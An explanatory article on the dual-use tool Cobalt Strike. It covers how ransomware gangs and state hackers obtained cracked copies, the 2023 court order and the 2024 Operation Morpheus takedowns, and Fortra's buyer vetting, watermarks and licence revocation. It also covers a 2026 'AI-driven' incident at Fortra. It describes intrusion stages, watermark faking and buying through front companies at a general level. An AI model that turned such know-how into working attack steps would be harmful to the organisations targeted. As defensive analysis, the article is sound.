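# Cobalt Strike: its criminal misuse, the takedowns of 2023 and 2024, and their lessons for AI attack tools

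## What Cobalt Strike does, and what happened in 2023 and 2024

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for imitating an intruder inside a computer network. Security teams buy it to find out whether an organisation's defenders would notice a patient attacker and how they would respond. The American company Fortra makes the program and sells it only to customers it has vetted. Ransomware gangs and state-sponsored groups have nonetheless used cracked and leaked copies for years, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident*.

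Cobalt Strike is a dual-use tool, meaning that its functions serve both authorised testing and crime. A US civil court case in 2023 and a police investigation that culminated in June 2024 both tried to stop criminals from using it. Their results are relevant to the newer problem of AI attack frameworks, which are software that directs language-model agents through the stages of an intrusion. In early December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using autonomous AI frameworks against government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026). Security testers also have lawful uses for AI attack frameworks.

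### Why organisations pay to be attacked

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Testers look for unpatched software and incorrect settings, then give the client a list of things to fix. According to *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, such testing goes beyond automated scanning and needs people with demonstrable skill, who work within limits of time and resources.

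While a penetration test looks for security holes, a red team imitates a real intruder over days or weeks, sometimes months, to see whether the defenders notice. The glossary entry *red team exercise*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The attempt can target staff as well as machines, so the team may trick an employee by email if the rules of the exercise allow it.

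An early post on the product's blog, now on Fortra's site, gives the reason for hiring someone to attack a network as "Security Operations", meaning the people who monitor the network and respond to break-ins. The post acknowledges that hired attackers have less time and money than real ones and have to obey the law, and that a full-scale engagement tests the assessors' skill as much as the client's security. It also mentions another motive, which is to convince executives that their company can be hacked.

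The two services are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. The same post counts a "full scope" penetration test, in which the team breaks in from outside and steals data, as one model of red-team work. Other models are war games in a laboratory network and scripted exercises in which the attackers are given access because the goal is to train the defenders. Some teams keep their access for long periods to learn what an intruder would know after years inside the network, such as its layout, the passwords of important accounts, and which employee handles what.

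### One authorised exercise

In 2022 a large American infrastructure operator asked the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to break into its network. CISA did so over three months and published an account in February 2023 without naming the operator.

CISA does this work on request, and before the exercise it agreed on the outline with a few people inside the organization. These "trusted agents" also chose the targets, two sensitive business systems. In commercial work, testers get permission through a signed contract with rules of engagement that cover what they may touch and whom they should call if something breaks.

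The team then wrote tailored emails to seven employees. Two of them were deceived, and each gave the team access to a workstation. A second round of emails put a lasting implant on a third machine. Cobalt Strike's own implant, Beacon, is a program that runs on a compromised machine. It contacts a team server, the machine from which the operator controls Beacons, to collect orders and return results. A team server is one kind of command-and-control server, the general name for a computer that sends orders to compromised ones. CISA's team ran several such servers at a cloud company, alongside a second tool called Merlin, and kept all the assessment data on those servers.

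From there the operators moved between machines and then between sites, until they had full control of workstations adjacent to the two targets. They reached neither target, because multifactor authentication stopped them at one and they ran out of time at the other.

After trying to avoid detection in the first phase, the team deliberately tried to attract attention in the second. It staged 13 events and compared the defenders' responses with what they should have done. Ten events drew no reported reaction, including the creation of new administrator accounts and the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In the other three, staff isolated a machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack that encrypted nothing. CISA's summary that the organisation detected nothing throughout therefore slightly overstates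 the failures recorded in its own table.

The network was reasonably well run. The organisation commissioned regular penetration tests. The red team found no easily exploitable service on more than three million internet-facing addresses, and it could not crack any of the passwords from 610 service accounts. A test of the perimeter alone would have produced mostly favourable results. The red team showed that the alarms did not work by imitating an intruder inside the network for weeks.

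### The same functions in other hands

That story would change very little without the agreement with the trusted agents. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says a Beacon gives a criminal remote access to the victim's machine and ways to profile it, bring in ransomware, and steal data for extortion. CISA's team wanted the access and profiling for its exercise and would have needed the other two to make it realistic. In ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*, the cyber-resilience consultant David Ferbrache likewise says the tool offers malicious users remote access to a target.

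Several of the product's selling points would suit a criminal gang without any changes. Fortra explains that multiple operators can share one team server, follow a common log and hand compromised machines to one another. Buyers can also change Beacon's traffic so that it resembles different malware each time, which lets a red team give defenders varied practice but also helps criminals hide. The NCA says criminals need little skill or money to use the tool because legal versions come with free training guides and videos. About the only feature with no obvious criminal use is the reporting, which Fortra designed to help train defenders after an exercise.

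Fortra could not simply remove the dangerous features, because Cobalt Strike is meant to test whether anyone notices a quiet intruder. A version that made its presence obvious, or lost access to a machine at the first restart, would be safer to sell but useless for that test.

A tester differs from a thief in having an agreement with the target, and nobody can detect that agreement from the code or the network traffic. Even defenders who perform well run into this problem. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later exercise, using a different tool, in which the defenders found the intruders and cut off much of their access. When they discovered the red team on an important management server, the trusted agents had to tell them that the activity was the red team's. CISA notes that in a real compromise the organisation would have had to shut that server down. The red team had got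 in through a hidden entry point on a web server, apparently left over from someone else's earlier security testing. The defenders had not known it was there, and a criminal could have used it just as easily.

A Cobalt Strike licence allows someone to use the software, but not to attack a network without its owner's permission. An unlicensed copy is any copy run without the permission of the maker, Fortra, whether cracked, leaked or stolen. A cracked copy is one that somebody has altered to run without a valid licence. A paying customer could use a licensed copy against a company that never agreed to it, and a tester with a proper contract could use a pirated copy, which would wrong Fortra rather than the client. Fortra can check who has a licence much more easily than who has a network owner's permission, so most control over Cobalt Strike has worked through the licence. The licence is an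 imperfect proxy for that permission, but a reasonable one, because criminals have good reason to avoid a vendor that asks for a name.

### From one developer's project to a standard product

Raphael Mudge, who had worked as a security researcher for the US Air Force and as a penetration tester, created Cobalt Strike in 2012. Fortra's profile on the product's site, *Raphael Mudge*, traces the work to 2010 and Armitage, a free graphical front end for the attack toolkit Metasploit. Mudge built Armitage to try out ways for red-team members to work together. His company, Strategic Cyber, sold Cobalt Strike commercially.

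In a sale announcement that Fortra still hosts, Mudge recalled that security in 2012 focused on keeping intruders out, with less thought given to what happened once they got in. Cobalt Strike was made to address what happened after a break-in. Fortra's *Adversary Simulation and Red Team Operations*, the product's home page, describes it as one of the first publicly available command-and-control frameworks for red teams. Mudge's company saw the potential for harm from the beginning. It vetted buyers and charged them significant fees, according to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*.

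The Minnesota software firm HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought Strategic Cyber in 2020. It announced the purchase on 4 March, according to a statement from the security company SpecterOps (2020). HelpSystems already owned Core Impact, a penetration-testing product from 2003, and wanted to offer it alongside Cobalt Strike. In its press release, on Fortra's site, HelpSystems said that thousands of security testers relied on Cobalt Strike. Mudge stayed through the handover, left the field in 2021 and returned in 2025 with his own projects.

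Cobalt Strike is still widely used for lawful purposes. Fortra lists government agencies, Fortune 500 companies and security consultancies as customers. Vendors tend to describe their markets generously, but CISA's choice of the tool for its 2022 exercise supports the claim. Fortra is also still investing in the business. In April 2026, Fortra (2026) announced the purchase of Zero-Point Security, a British firm that trains red teams. Any measure against pirated copies has had to avoid disrupting this lawful business.

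### Two actions, and their dates

Different parties led two actions against Cobalt Strike, fifteen months apart. People who refer to an international operation against it in 2023 are usually combining the two.

The 2023 action was a civil case. On 31 March a federal court in New York allowed three private parties to disrupt the servers behind the pirated copies: Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about threats. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced the order on 6 April. The FBI and Europol, the European Union's police agency, collaborated on the case but did not bring it. It is mistaken for an international police operation, perhaps because it had partners and targets in many countries.

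The NCA led the police operation, Morpheus, which culminated in a week of takedowns from 24 to 28 June 2024, with Europol coordinating forces from several countries. According to Europol's announcement, preserved in Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024), the investigation began in 2021, and Europol's cybercrime centre supported it from September of that year. September 2021 is the earliest firm date, and it fits the NCA's figure of "more than two-and-a-half years". The police had been at work for about eighteen months when the New York court ruled.

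| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Police investigation under way, with Europol's support | NCA and partner forces |
| 31 March 2023 | Civil court order against servers running pirated copies | Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through a US court |
| 24–28 June 2024 | Week of takedowns | NCA and partner forces, with Europol coordinating |
| March 2025 | First two years' results | Fortra |
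| December 2026 | Announcement that every current licence key is void, after a security incident | Fortra |

Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* dates Operation Morpheus to July 2024, when the police announced it, not when they acted. The last entry in the table belongs to neither campaign. In *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, Harrison (2026) announced on 7 December that Fortra had revoked all current keys and was issuing new ones, following what the company calls an "AI-driven cybersecurity event".

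Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it could observe had fallen by 80% over two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* linked the fall to the campaign that began in 2023, whereas Martin, writing for the same outlet in December 2026, said the police action of 2024 contributed to it. The two-year period covers both, so the overall figure cannot show how much either one achieved.

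## How criminals and state hackers came to use it

Attackers were using Cobalt Strike by 2016, four years after its release. At first they were mostly well funded. The email-security company Proofpoint attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified from 2016 to 2018 to state-backed groups or large criminal organisations (*Cobalt Strike*, 2021). By 2020 criminals were behind most of the campaigns that Proofpoint could attribute, and many had far fewer resources than the early users. Copies also became much easier to get over the same period.

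### How copies reached them

Most offenders did not need to deal with the maker, because one cracked copy could serve any number of people. Proofpoint dates a cracked version of Cobalt Strike 4.0 to March 2020. Other users bought copies on hacking forums. Fortra tried to have the copies removed from the internet. Its associate vice president Bob Erdman said the company had issued hundreds of copyright notices and other legal actions, according to The Record's *Microsoft, Fortra get legal permission to counter Cobalt Strike abuse*.

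In late 2020, code for Cobalt Strike appeared on a public code-sharing site. Darktrace's *Detecting Cobalt Strike with AI* describes it as a decompiled version, meaning that someone had turned the finished program back into something close to its original source code. The licence check was present but inactive, and users said the program worked much like the commercial one. The code was more useful than a cracked copy because anyone with the skill could now alter it. People usually call this a leak, though decompiling requires only a copy of the program, not a break-in at the company that wrote it.

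A criminal could also steal a licence from a real customer. That would provide a current version, and investigators who traced the licence would find the customer. There is less evidence for this route. Krebs on Security (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that gangs frequently abused stolen or "ill-gotten" licences, and Microsoft mentioned that Fortra helps customers find out whether someone has compromised theirs, but neither gave a number. Martin noted that when Fortra revoked every licence key in December 2026, it did not disclose whether the intruders had taken any licensing material.

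The remaining route was to buy the product under false pretences. Fortra checks its buyers, so a gang would need a front company or a genuine business willing to buy on its behalf. The best-known account of such a purchase involves the ransomware gang Conti, but it is probably wrong.

### The disputed Conti purchase

Conti was the most profitable ransomware gang of 2021, with at least $180 million in revenue. In February 2022 it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by publishing the gang's internal chats. The leak contained more than 168,000 messages, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the gang's business. Within days, journalists and security companies began publishing what they found in the chats.

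Krebs reported that Conti spent months and $60,000 getting a valid Cobalt Strike licence. The licence itself appeared to cost about $30,000, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang.

Trellix's *Conti Leaks*, which relied on native Russian speakers, describes a very similar deal in the chats for Carbon Black, a defensive program that looks for intruders on a company's machines. In April 2021 a manager called Mango asked a colleague whether 60,000 was a lot to pay for "Carbon". Half would go to the firm doing the buying and half would pay for the product on 250 computers. A week later Mango seems to have bought it through a French firm for €14,800, plus 20% for converting bitcoin and the promised 30,000 for the firm. If the fee was also in euros, the total was about €48,000.

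Varonis' *ContiLeaks* names the same product and amounts. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti’s internal data* (2022) also reports that the gang managed to buy Carbon Black. KELA's analysis lists Cobalt Strike among Conti's tools but doesn't mention the gang buying it.

Krebs most likely attached the Carbon Black deal to the wrong product, since the $60,000 figure, the even split and the legitimate middleman all match. The mistake would have been easy to make. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) describes missing messages, encrypted messages and Russian slang that automatic translation turned into nonsense. Conti may have bought Cobalt Strike in some other exchange, but the $60,000 is not good evidence of what a licence cost a criminal.

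The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for the product. Conti paid a real business roughly twice the software's price as a fee for buying security software on its behalf, so that it could test its malware against it. According to WIRED's *The Workaday Life of the World's Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*, it also created fake companies to try to buy antivirus systems. A gang could attempt the same with Cobalt Strike, and a vendor would find it harder to reject a real company with a trading history than a fake one. In this case the money was wasted. When Mango asked in July 2021 why nobody was using Carbon Black, the gang's leader, Stern, replied that the team that had wanted it no longer did.

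### Why they chose it

Conti's intruders used Cobalt Strike once they were inside a network, although the gang could have managed without it. KELA found that Conti employed more than 100 people in July 2021 and budgeted $164,800 for that month's salaries. The gang's programmers maintained several malware families of their own, including Trickbot, which started as a tool for stealing bank logins and later gave the gang its first access to many victims.

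Attackers used Cobalt Strike partly to avoid the expense of building, testing and maintaining their own equivalent. Fortra's paying customers had already financed that work. Proofpoint's researchers thought the program made weak groups more capable and gave strong ones little reason to develop a replacement. It also had a record of working. Don Smith of the security company Sophos, whom Martin quotes, said it had "proven to be highly effective" as a back door into victims' networks.

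A standard product also made hiring easier. Check Point Research found that Conti called the employees who took over victims' networks "hackers" and "pentesters". One manager told an applicant that the company made software for penetration testers. Some recruits did have a background in penetration testing. One former red-team member broke into the gang's chat server to speak to Stern directly, and later got a job.

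An unhappy partner of the gang, who used the name m1Geelka, leaked its training material in August 2021. He complained that Conti recruited penetration testers and paid them $1,500 while the leaders divided up the money, according to ThreatDown's *Ransomware turncoat leaks Conti data, lifts the lid on the ransomware business*. The leak included the addresses of Conti's team servers. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, translated the gang's playbook and a Cobalt Strike manual that the playbook's writers had consulted. Members left often and Conti was always recruiting, according to WIRED's reading of the later chats. With such turnover, it helped to have a tool that new employees might already know or could learn from an existing manual.

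Using a widely shared tool also made Conti harder to identify. Malware written in-house can be traced to its authors, so Conti had outside experts check that its teams' code did not overlap. The precaution failed in August 2021 because someone had left a Trickbot component in a new ransomware program called Diavol. Researchers used it to connect the two, and one of the managers was furious. Cobalt Strike revealed much less about who was behind an attack, because lawful testers and dozens of unrelated groups used it too. Proofpoint pointed out that an organisation whose own red team used the program might mistake a real attack for an exercise.

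Attribution became much harder for Proofpoint, which could link only 15% of the Cobalt Strike campaigns it saw between 2019 and mid-2021 to a known group. Some of the added difficulty probably came from obscure newcomers, whom researchers would have struggled to name whatever tools they used. Using a common tool also didn't hide attackers completely. When Trellix compared the network addresses in the Conti chats with its own data, many matched servers it had previously associated with Trickbot and Cobalt Strike, and a good number were still running.

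### From a spreadsheet to a national shutdown

Conti's 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) is unusually well documented because the HSE's board commissioned and published an independent review. The HSE provides the country's public health services and has 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. The review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), reconstructs the intrusion almost day by day.

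| Date in 2021 | Stage | What the attackers did | Where Cobalt Strike appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | First access | Infected one workstation when an employee opened a spreadsheet from an email | Not reported |
| 23–31 March | Foothold | Made sure their access would survive a restart, then ran further tools | Antivirus software detected it on that workstation on 31 March |
| 1 April–6 May | Pause | Nothing significant that investigators could find | Not reported |
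| 7–12 May | Spread | Took over powerful administrator accounts and broke into HSE servers and seven hospitals | Antivirus software detected it on two machines at one hospital on 10 May |
| 12–13 May | Theft | Opened files, packed them into archives and visited file-sharing sites | Not reported |
| 14 May | Encryption | Ran the Conti ransomware at about 1 a.m. | Not reported |

The attackers used Cobalt Strike between breaking in and encrypting the files, while they were securing their access and moving from machine to machine. Its presence was therefore a useful warning, and the first sign of it came more than six weeks before the encryption. But the HSE's antivirus software was set to record threats without blocking them, and nobody opened an investigation.

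There were other chances to catch the attack. The hospital that had alerts on 10 May asked its security contractor whether Cobalt Strike was a concern. The contractor said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the files. On 13 May, HSE staff investigated suspicious traffic reported by another hospital and wrongly concluded that this hospital was the source.

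Organisations that acted on their alerts did much better. The hospital that had reported the traffic then reset 4,500 passwords and tightened its defences, and the attackers never ran the ransomware there. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning on 13 May and had new detection software on most of its machines in time to stop the encryption almost everywhere.

The HSE switched off all its systems on the morning of 14 May, and doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. The Irish government refused to pay. The attackers released the decryption key anyway on 20 May, but the recovery still took more than four months. PwC's timeline identifies the attackers' tool as Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* adds that their copy was cracked.

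Other gangs moved much faster. SecurityWeek described a 2020 attack with Ryuk, a ransomware program whose operators worked with Conti's members. The attack took 29 hours from the first malware running on a machine to ransomware across the network, so defenders would have had only hours to respond to an alert. Cobalt Strike again came between the first malware and the ransomware, as the main point from which the attackers reached other machines.

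### A spy agency with the same tool

In December 2020 investigators revealed that intruders had hidden a back door in network-monitoring software from the American company SolarWinds. Organisations that installed the software unknowingly let the intruders in, and the intruders then concentrated on a relatively small number of them. Investigators attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and found Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the tools. According to Proofpoint, the group responsible had used Cobalt Strike since at least 2018.

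These attackers had plenty of money and skill, and had already corrupted a supplier's product without being noticed. They wrote their own tool for the difficult first step and adapted a commercial one for part of the work that followed. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude* (2021) mentions a customised version of Beacon, and Proofpoint says the group often built its own software for loading Beacon so that the traffic would blend in. One plausible motive for using a commercial tool is saving effort. Another is that if a victim discovered Beacon, it would not point to Moscow as a unique Russian program might.

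Besides the SolarWinds attack, Beacon also featured in the compromise of SITA, an IT company that works with hundreds of airlines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By 2023 Microsoft had seen hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Governments could afford a licence, but they had as much reason as criminals to stay anonymous.

Prosecutors could sometimes identify spies too, even though thousands of other people used the same tool. In September 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against several people it associated with APT41, a group with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The indictment described how they had used Cobalt Strike.

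### What the early figures counted

The two best-known figures on the harm come from Microsoft's announcement of its 2023 court case. Microsoft linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Those families include Conti and LockBit, another large ransomware operation. The count covers attacks by gangs known to use Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft did not say that the program played a part in every one. The Record, however, reported that attackers had used it in all 68. Microsoft gave no start date for the count.

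The larger figure is Microsoft's estimate that hackers used cracked copies to "try and infect" about 1.5 million devices over two years, up to roughly the time of the court order. It counts attempts, and an unknown share of them failed.

Security companies had published their own counts before then, each based on a limited view of attacks. Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% from 2019 to 2020, but it declined to give CyberScoop the underlying numbers, so the rise could have started from a small base. Proofpoint also mainly sees the start of an attack, such as the email and the first program it delivers, so it would have missed many Beacons that intruders installed later, as they did in Ireland.

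The DFIR Report's *Cobalt Strike, a Defender's Guide* (August 2021) said that attackers had used Cobalt Strike in most of the intrusions its analysts had tracked, after other malware had provided the first access. That is good evidence of how common the tool was in serious break-ins, though only among the cases this group studied. Darktrace says that 66% of ransomware attacks involved Cobalt Strike even before the decompiled code appeared, but the source of that figure is unclear.

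The dates also make it hard to attribute the growth to any single release. Proofpoint compared all of 2020 with all of 2019. The cracked version of March 2020 was available for most of that year and could have contributed, but the decompiled code came too late in the year to explain much of the rise.

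## Vetting buyers, tracing copies and revoking licences

Fortra checks who is buying Cobalt Strike and where they are, issues a key, marks the program's output with a number that can identify the customer, restricts downloads, and ends the licence by expiry or revocation. These controls bind only people who deal with Fortra, which most offenders never did, but they can still limit how many copies leak and how current those copies are.

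### Who is asking, and why

In its compliance statement, Fortra acknowledges that it wants Cobalt Strike to closely resemble the malware it imitates, and that the potential for misuse grows as the resemblance improves. Staff screen every order and trial request for signs of deception, then assess the risk, including whether the buyer has a plausible use for the program. Buyers agree to ethical use in the licence contract, and some must also sign a statement that spells out what they may do.

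Raphael Mudge described one such check in a 2019 post that Fortra still hosts. A detective in a small-town police department had apparently asked for a trial. The email came from the department's government domain, and Mudge's company had no concerns about the department's identity or location, but it refused because it couldn't see why a small police department would need Cobalt Strike.

A few days later, an oddly written follow-up arrived from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The first part of the address turned out to be the model name of an internet-connected printer. Mudge's company concluded that someone had broken into the department's systems, so it phoned the department to warn them.

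An identity check alone would have let that request through. The question about purpose stopped it, but would also have stopped a real detective with an unusual project. Lawful buyers therefore face questions and some refusals. They also can't know in advance what will count against them, because the company keeps its warning signs secret.

Mudge wrote that screening reduced the risk without eliminating it. Screening is probably weakest against a genuine security firm that intends to pass its copy on, since the firm has a real identity and a plausible purpose. Conti bought a defensive product through a willing company in this way. The price is not much of a barrier to a gang like Conti either. Binary Defense's *Cracked Version CobaltStrike 4.0 Now Available to Threat Actors* put it at $3,500 in 2020.

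The maker has been fairly open about these limits. In March 2021 it responded to the use of Cobalt Strike against Vietnamese human rights defenders. It condemned the misuse and said it vetted everyone who "legitimately purchases" the technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cobalt Strike response to use of its technology* (2021). The fuller text, *Cobalt Strike response to Business and Human Rights issue* (2021), adds that such a tool will "inevitably" be misappropriated occasionally. Both statements can be true, because people who use pirated copies never go through the vetting that buyers do.

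### Where the copy is going

Cobalt Strike is also subject to American export controls. The US Department of Commerce placed it in class 5D002.c.1, part of a category for information-security software. The class determines which countries and kinds of user Fortra may supply, and under what circumstances. Fortra checks every export order and foreign trial request against the government's lists of prohibited parties, which include people sanctioned for malicious hacking. It also tells the US government about all its export sales and trials.

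A security team outside the United States therefore has to accept that the US government will learn of its purchase, and it may find the product harder to get. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* observed that export rules and strict licensing together made buying difficult for foreign organisations as well as for criminals.

Checking orders against the lists can identify a sanctioned buyer who uses a known name, but people can copy the software across a border without placing an order. The state-backed hackers that Microsoft observed were using cracked copies.

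### The key and the file

An approved customer receives a licence key. According to an older post on Fortra's site, the key mainly proves to the maker's server that the customer may still receive updates. Cobalt Strike itself checks an encrypted authorisation file, which the update program fetches from Fortra's server. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that Cobalt Strike will not start without a valid one.

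Cobalt Strike contacts Fortra only during the update process. Customers can download the program and its authorisation file on one machine and carry both into a closed network. This suits red teams that work on isolated systems, and clients who wouldn't want a software vendor to be notified whenever someone tests their defences. But it also means that Fortra cannot remotely disable a copy it has already delivered.

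Expiry works without any such connection because the end date is in the file. The team server checks the date at startup and once a day, and warns operators from 45 days before it. If the licence expires during an engagement, the server runs for another 14 days and then shuts down. This gives a lawful team that forgot to renew time to do so. Someone with a stolen file can use it for the rest of the licence term and also gets the extra 14 days.

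As a simpler control, Fortra lets only customers and approved trial users download the program. The trial version is worse at evading defences, which makes it less useful to criminals but also gives honest evaluators a poorer idea of what the full product can do. Criminals still obtained trials. Recorded Future found that the pirated versions in circulation were often cracked trials.

According to Fortra's March 2025 update, when a site offers an unauthorised copy, the company keeps sending removal notices until the site complies, then watches in case the copy reappears. It also tries to trace copies to their source, which is the purpose of the watermark.

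### Tracing a copy to a customer

Cobalt Strike embeds a customer number, called a watermark, in its output, and this number can link the output to a licence. Licensed copies have carried a watermark since version 3.9. The number comes from the team server's authorisation file. Fortra's server assigns a new number each time it generates one of these files, so one customer can have several. This gives red teams some privacy, because an outsider can't automatically connect two of their operations through a shared number.

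The watermark gives customers a reason not to lend or sell their copies, and it can show Fortra whose copy has leaked. It is much less useful for finding the criminal, because even an unaltered watermark points to the customer who lost the copy. Most pirates alter it, according to NCC Group's *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* warns that watermarks are also easy to fake, which limits their value as evidence.

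A hospital that finds a suspicious Beacon with a readable watermark needs the police or a court to learn the customer's name from Fortra. In 2019, Mudge's policy was not to give private organisations customer records or "deconfliction", meaning confirmation that some activity belongs to an authorised test. Fortra said in April 2022 that it still followed that policy. It investigates tips but usually can't share the results, and it hands over records in response to valid legal process. The policy protects companies that would rather not reveal that they have hired testers to attack their systems.

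### Making the program harder to crack

Bob Erdman told ITPro that Fortra has added several licensing and security controls since it bought Cobalt Strike. Fortra's release notes give the dates of the main changes.

| Version | Date | What changed | Effect on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | December 2021 | Hidden watermarks that change constantly; tampering with them stops the program | None that Fortra mentioned |
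| 4.6 | April 2022 | Team server supplied as a native program instead of a Java archive | Customers had to download the release by hand, and scripts that automated updates were likely to fail |
| 4.8 | March 2023 | Team server checks the licence's expiry date every day | A server left running after a licence lapses eventually shuts down |
| 4.9 | September 2023 | An authorisation file works with one version only | Teams that test a new version while still working with an old one need separate files |

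The change in 4.6 came after Cobalt Strike's decompiled code appeared in late 2020. Java programs are easier to turn back into readable source code than native ones. Fortra described the change only as a step forward for product security, and says it deliberately reveals little about these measures.

Tying each file to one version makes a stolen file less useful. Before 4.9, a file issued for a new release would also run older ones. Fortra expected the change not to affect most customers, but recognised it could inconvenience those who test a release before using it on a client. These customers can generate a file for an older version on Fortra's website.

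These measures seem to have slowed the pirates. Version 4.0 came out in December 2019, and on 20 March 2020 analysts at Binary Defense found a fully working copy with the licensing restrictions removed. But in April 2022, four months after version 4.5 came out, Fortra said it had seen no credible report of a cracked copy of that version. Sellers were offering supposedly cracked copies of 4.5, but all turned out to be relabelled older versions.

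That was the vendor's assessment of its own product, after only a few months. Google's researchers said in November 2022 that cracked copies were typically at least one release behind the version paying customers had, SecurityWeek reported. Version 4.7 was current by then, so somebody could have cracked 4.5 or 4.6 in the meantime and Google's statement would still be true. When Microsoft went to court in 2023, it said it was targeting "cracked, legacy copies", which also suggests that most of the trouble came from old versions.

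### Why old copies keep working

When Fortra revokes a key, Fortra's server stops accepting it, and the customer immediately loses access to downloads, updates and new authorisation files. A copy that is already installed keeps working until its authorisation file expires, because it never checks with Fortra whether the key is still valid. After that, an honest customer has to get a new licence or stop using the software.

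None of this affects a cracked copy. Whoever cracked it has removed or disabled the licence check, so it keeps working after the expiry date and needs Fortra's server only for updates. If a criminal is using a stolen key to download new releases, revoking the key can stop further downloads, but it can't take back the releases already downloaded.

Criminals lose little by missing the updates. Bitdefender's *34 Cracked Versions of Cobalt Strike Hacking Tool Found in the Wild* quotes the Google engineer Greg Sinclair as saying that unauthorised versions are "just as powerful as their retail cousins", except that their users can't easily upgrade them. Remote access to a machine is just as useful to an extortionist when it comes from an old version. NCC Group found that version 4.0 stayed popular throughout 2020 and into January 2021.

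Old copies do have drawbacks for the gangs that use them. Defenders have had longer to learn to recognise these copies, which also lack later security fixes. In 2021 Fortra fixed a flaw that let someone crash a team server by flooding it with oversized screenshots, and in October 2022 it fixed one that could have let an outsider run code on an operator's computer.

Keeping pirates a version or two behind makes their copies easier to recognise, but that helps only if the victim acts on the warning. Ireland's health service had an alert weeks in advance and did not follow it up. A criminal doesn't need the latest release to attack a network like that, so the delay mostly helps organisations that already watch their alerts.

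### The incident of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Fortra noticed unusual activity and disabled some internet-facing services for Cobalt Strike and three other products, which Zorz lists as Brand Protection, Suspicious Email Analysis and Cloud Email Protection. The Cobalt Strike download server went offline at 15:38 UTC, according to *Оружие против хакеров не защитило собственного создателя* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the incident. Fortra called in an outside incident-response firm.

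Its status page carried no further news until 7 December, when Fortra announced that it had revoked every current licence key. It also announced version 4.13.1, which has the same functions as 4.13 but rejects 4.13 licences. Harrison wrote that the company hoped to get new licences to all customers by the end of that week. Anyone mid-engagement could keep using 4.13 until the licence expired.

Fortra revoked every key but let every installation continue because it could refuse the old keys only at its own server, and had no way to cancel the authorisation files already on customers' networks. A new version that accepts only new licences avoids this problem, but customers have to choose to install it.

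Harrison said Fortra believed the incident had affected neither Cobalt Strike customer information nor the download packages, but stressed that the investigation was continuing. The status page had slightly more cautious wording about customer data, that there was "no evidence" of a compromise. Neither statement is a finding, and the investigation could still overturn both.

Martin noted that Fortra had not said how the attackers got in, what they accessed, whether they had obtained any licensing material, or why it revoked every key. Fortra did not immediately respond to his request for comment. Antipov noted that the mass revocation could have been purely a precaution. Fortra's short list of things it believed to be safe did not include Cobalt Strike's source code or the system that issues licences.

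How much the revocation achieved depends on those missing details. If the intruders took only licence keys, the revocation should stop them from downloading the program with those keys. If they took a copy of 4.13 together with a valid authorisation file, that copy would probably run until the file expired, as a customer's would. Stolen source code would be worse, because a thief could build a version with no licence check. There is no public evidence that any of these thefts happened.

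Fortra has also not explained why it called the event "AI-driven". The phrase could describe an autonomous system that carried out the whole intrusion, or a person who used a chatbot to write a script. Martin placed the incident among a growing number that organisations have blamed on AI, often without saying what the AI did. The week before, the delivery company DoorDash had said hackers used AI tools to steal customer data, and the American Bar Association had blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for a ten-day website outage. Until Fortra says more, its incident is poor evidence of what AI attackers can do.

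The disruption to lawful users is clearer. Zorz reported that the download service was still offline on 8 December, more than a week after Fortra disconnected it. Every customer needed a new licence, including those who had done nothing wrong and lost nothing. Antipov pointed out that replacing the official keys would not by itself stop the pirated versions, which criminals distribute independently of Fortra.

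### What a thief could want from the maker

A company that restricts access to a dangerous tool also holds in one place much of what a criminal would need to get around the restriction. Fortra has the current version of Cobalt Strike, which is more useful than the older copies in circulation, and can issue valid licences. Its records can also link watermarks to customers, so a thief who had the records could frame a chosen company by putting its watermark on a pirated copy.

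The download server may be the most dangerous target. Fortra's customers install its software to break into other organisations' networks, with permission. If an intruder secretly altered the packages, some customers could carry a hidden back door into the networks they had been hired to test. The attackers who corrupted SolarWinds's software reached their victims in much the same way. Fortra's statement about the packages is therefore the most important of its early assurances, and the one it most needs to support with a finished investigation.

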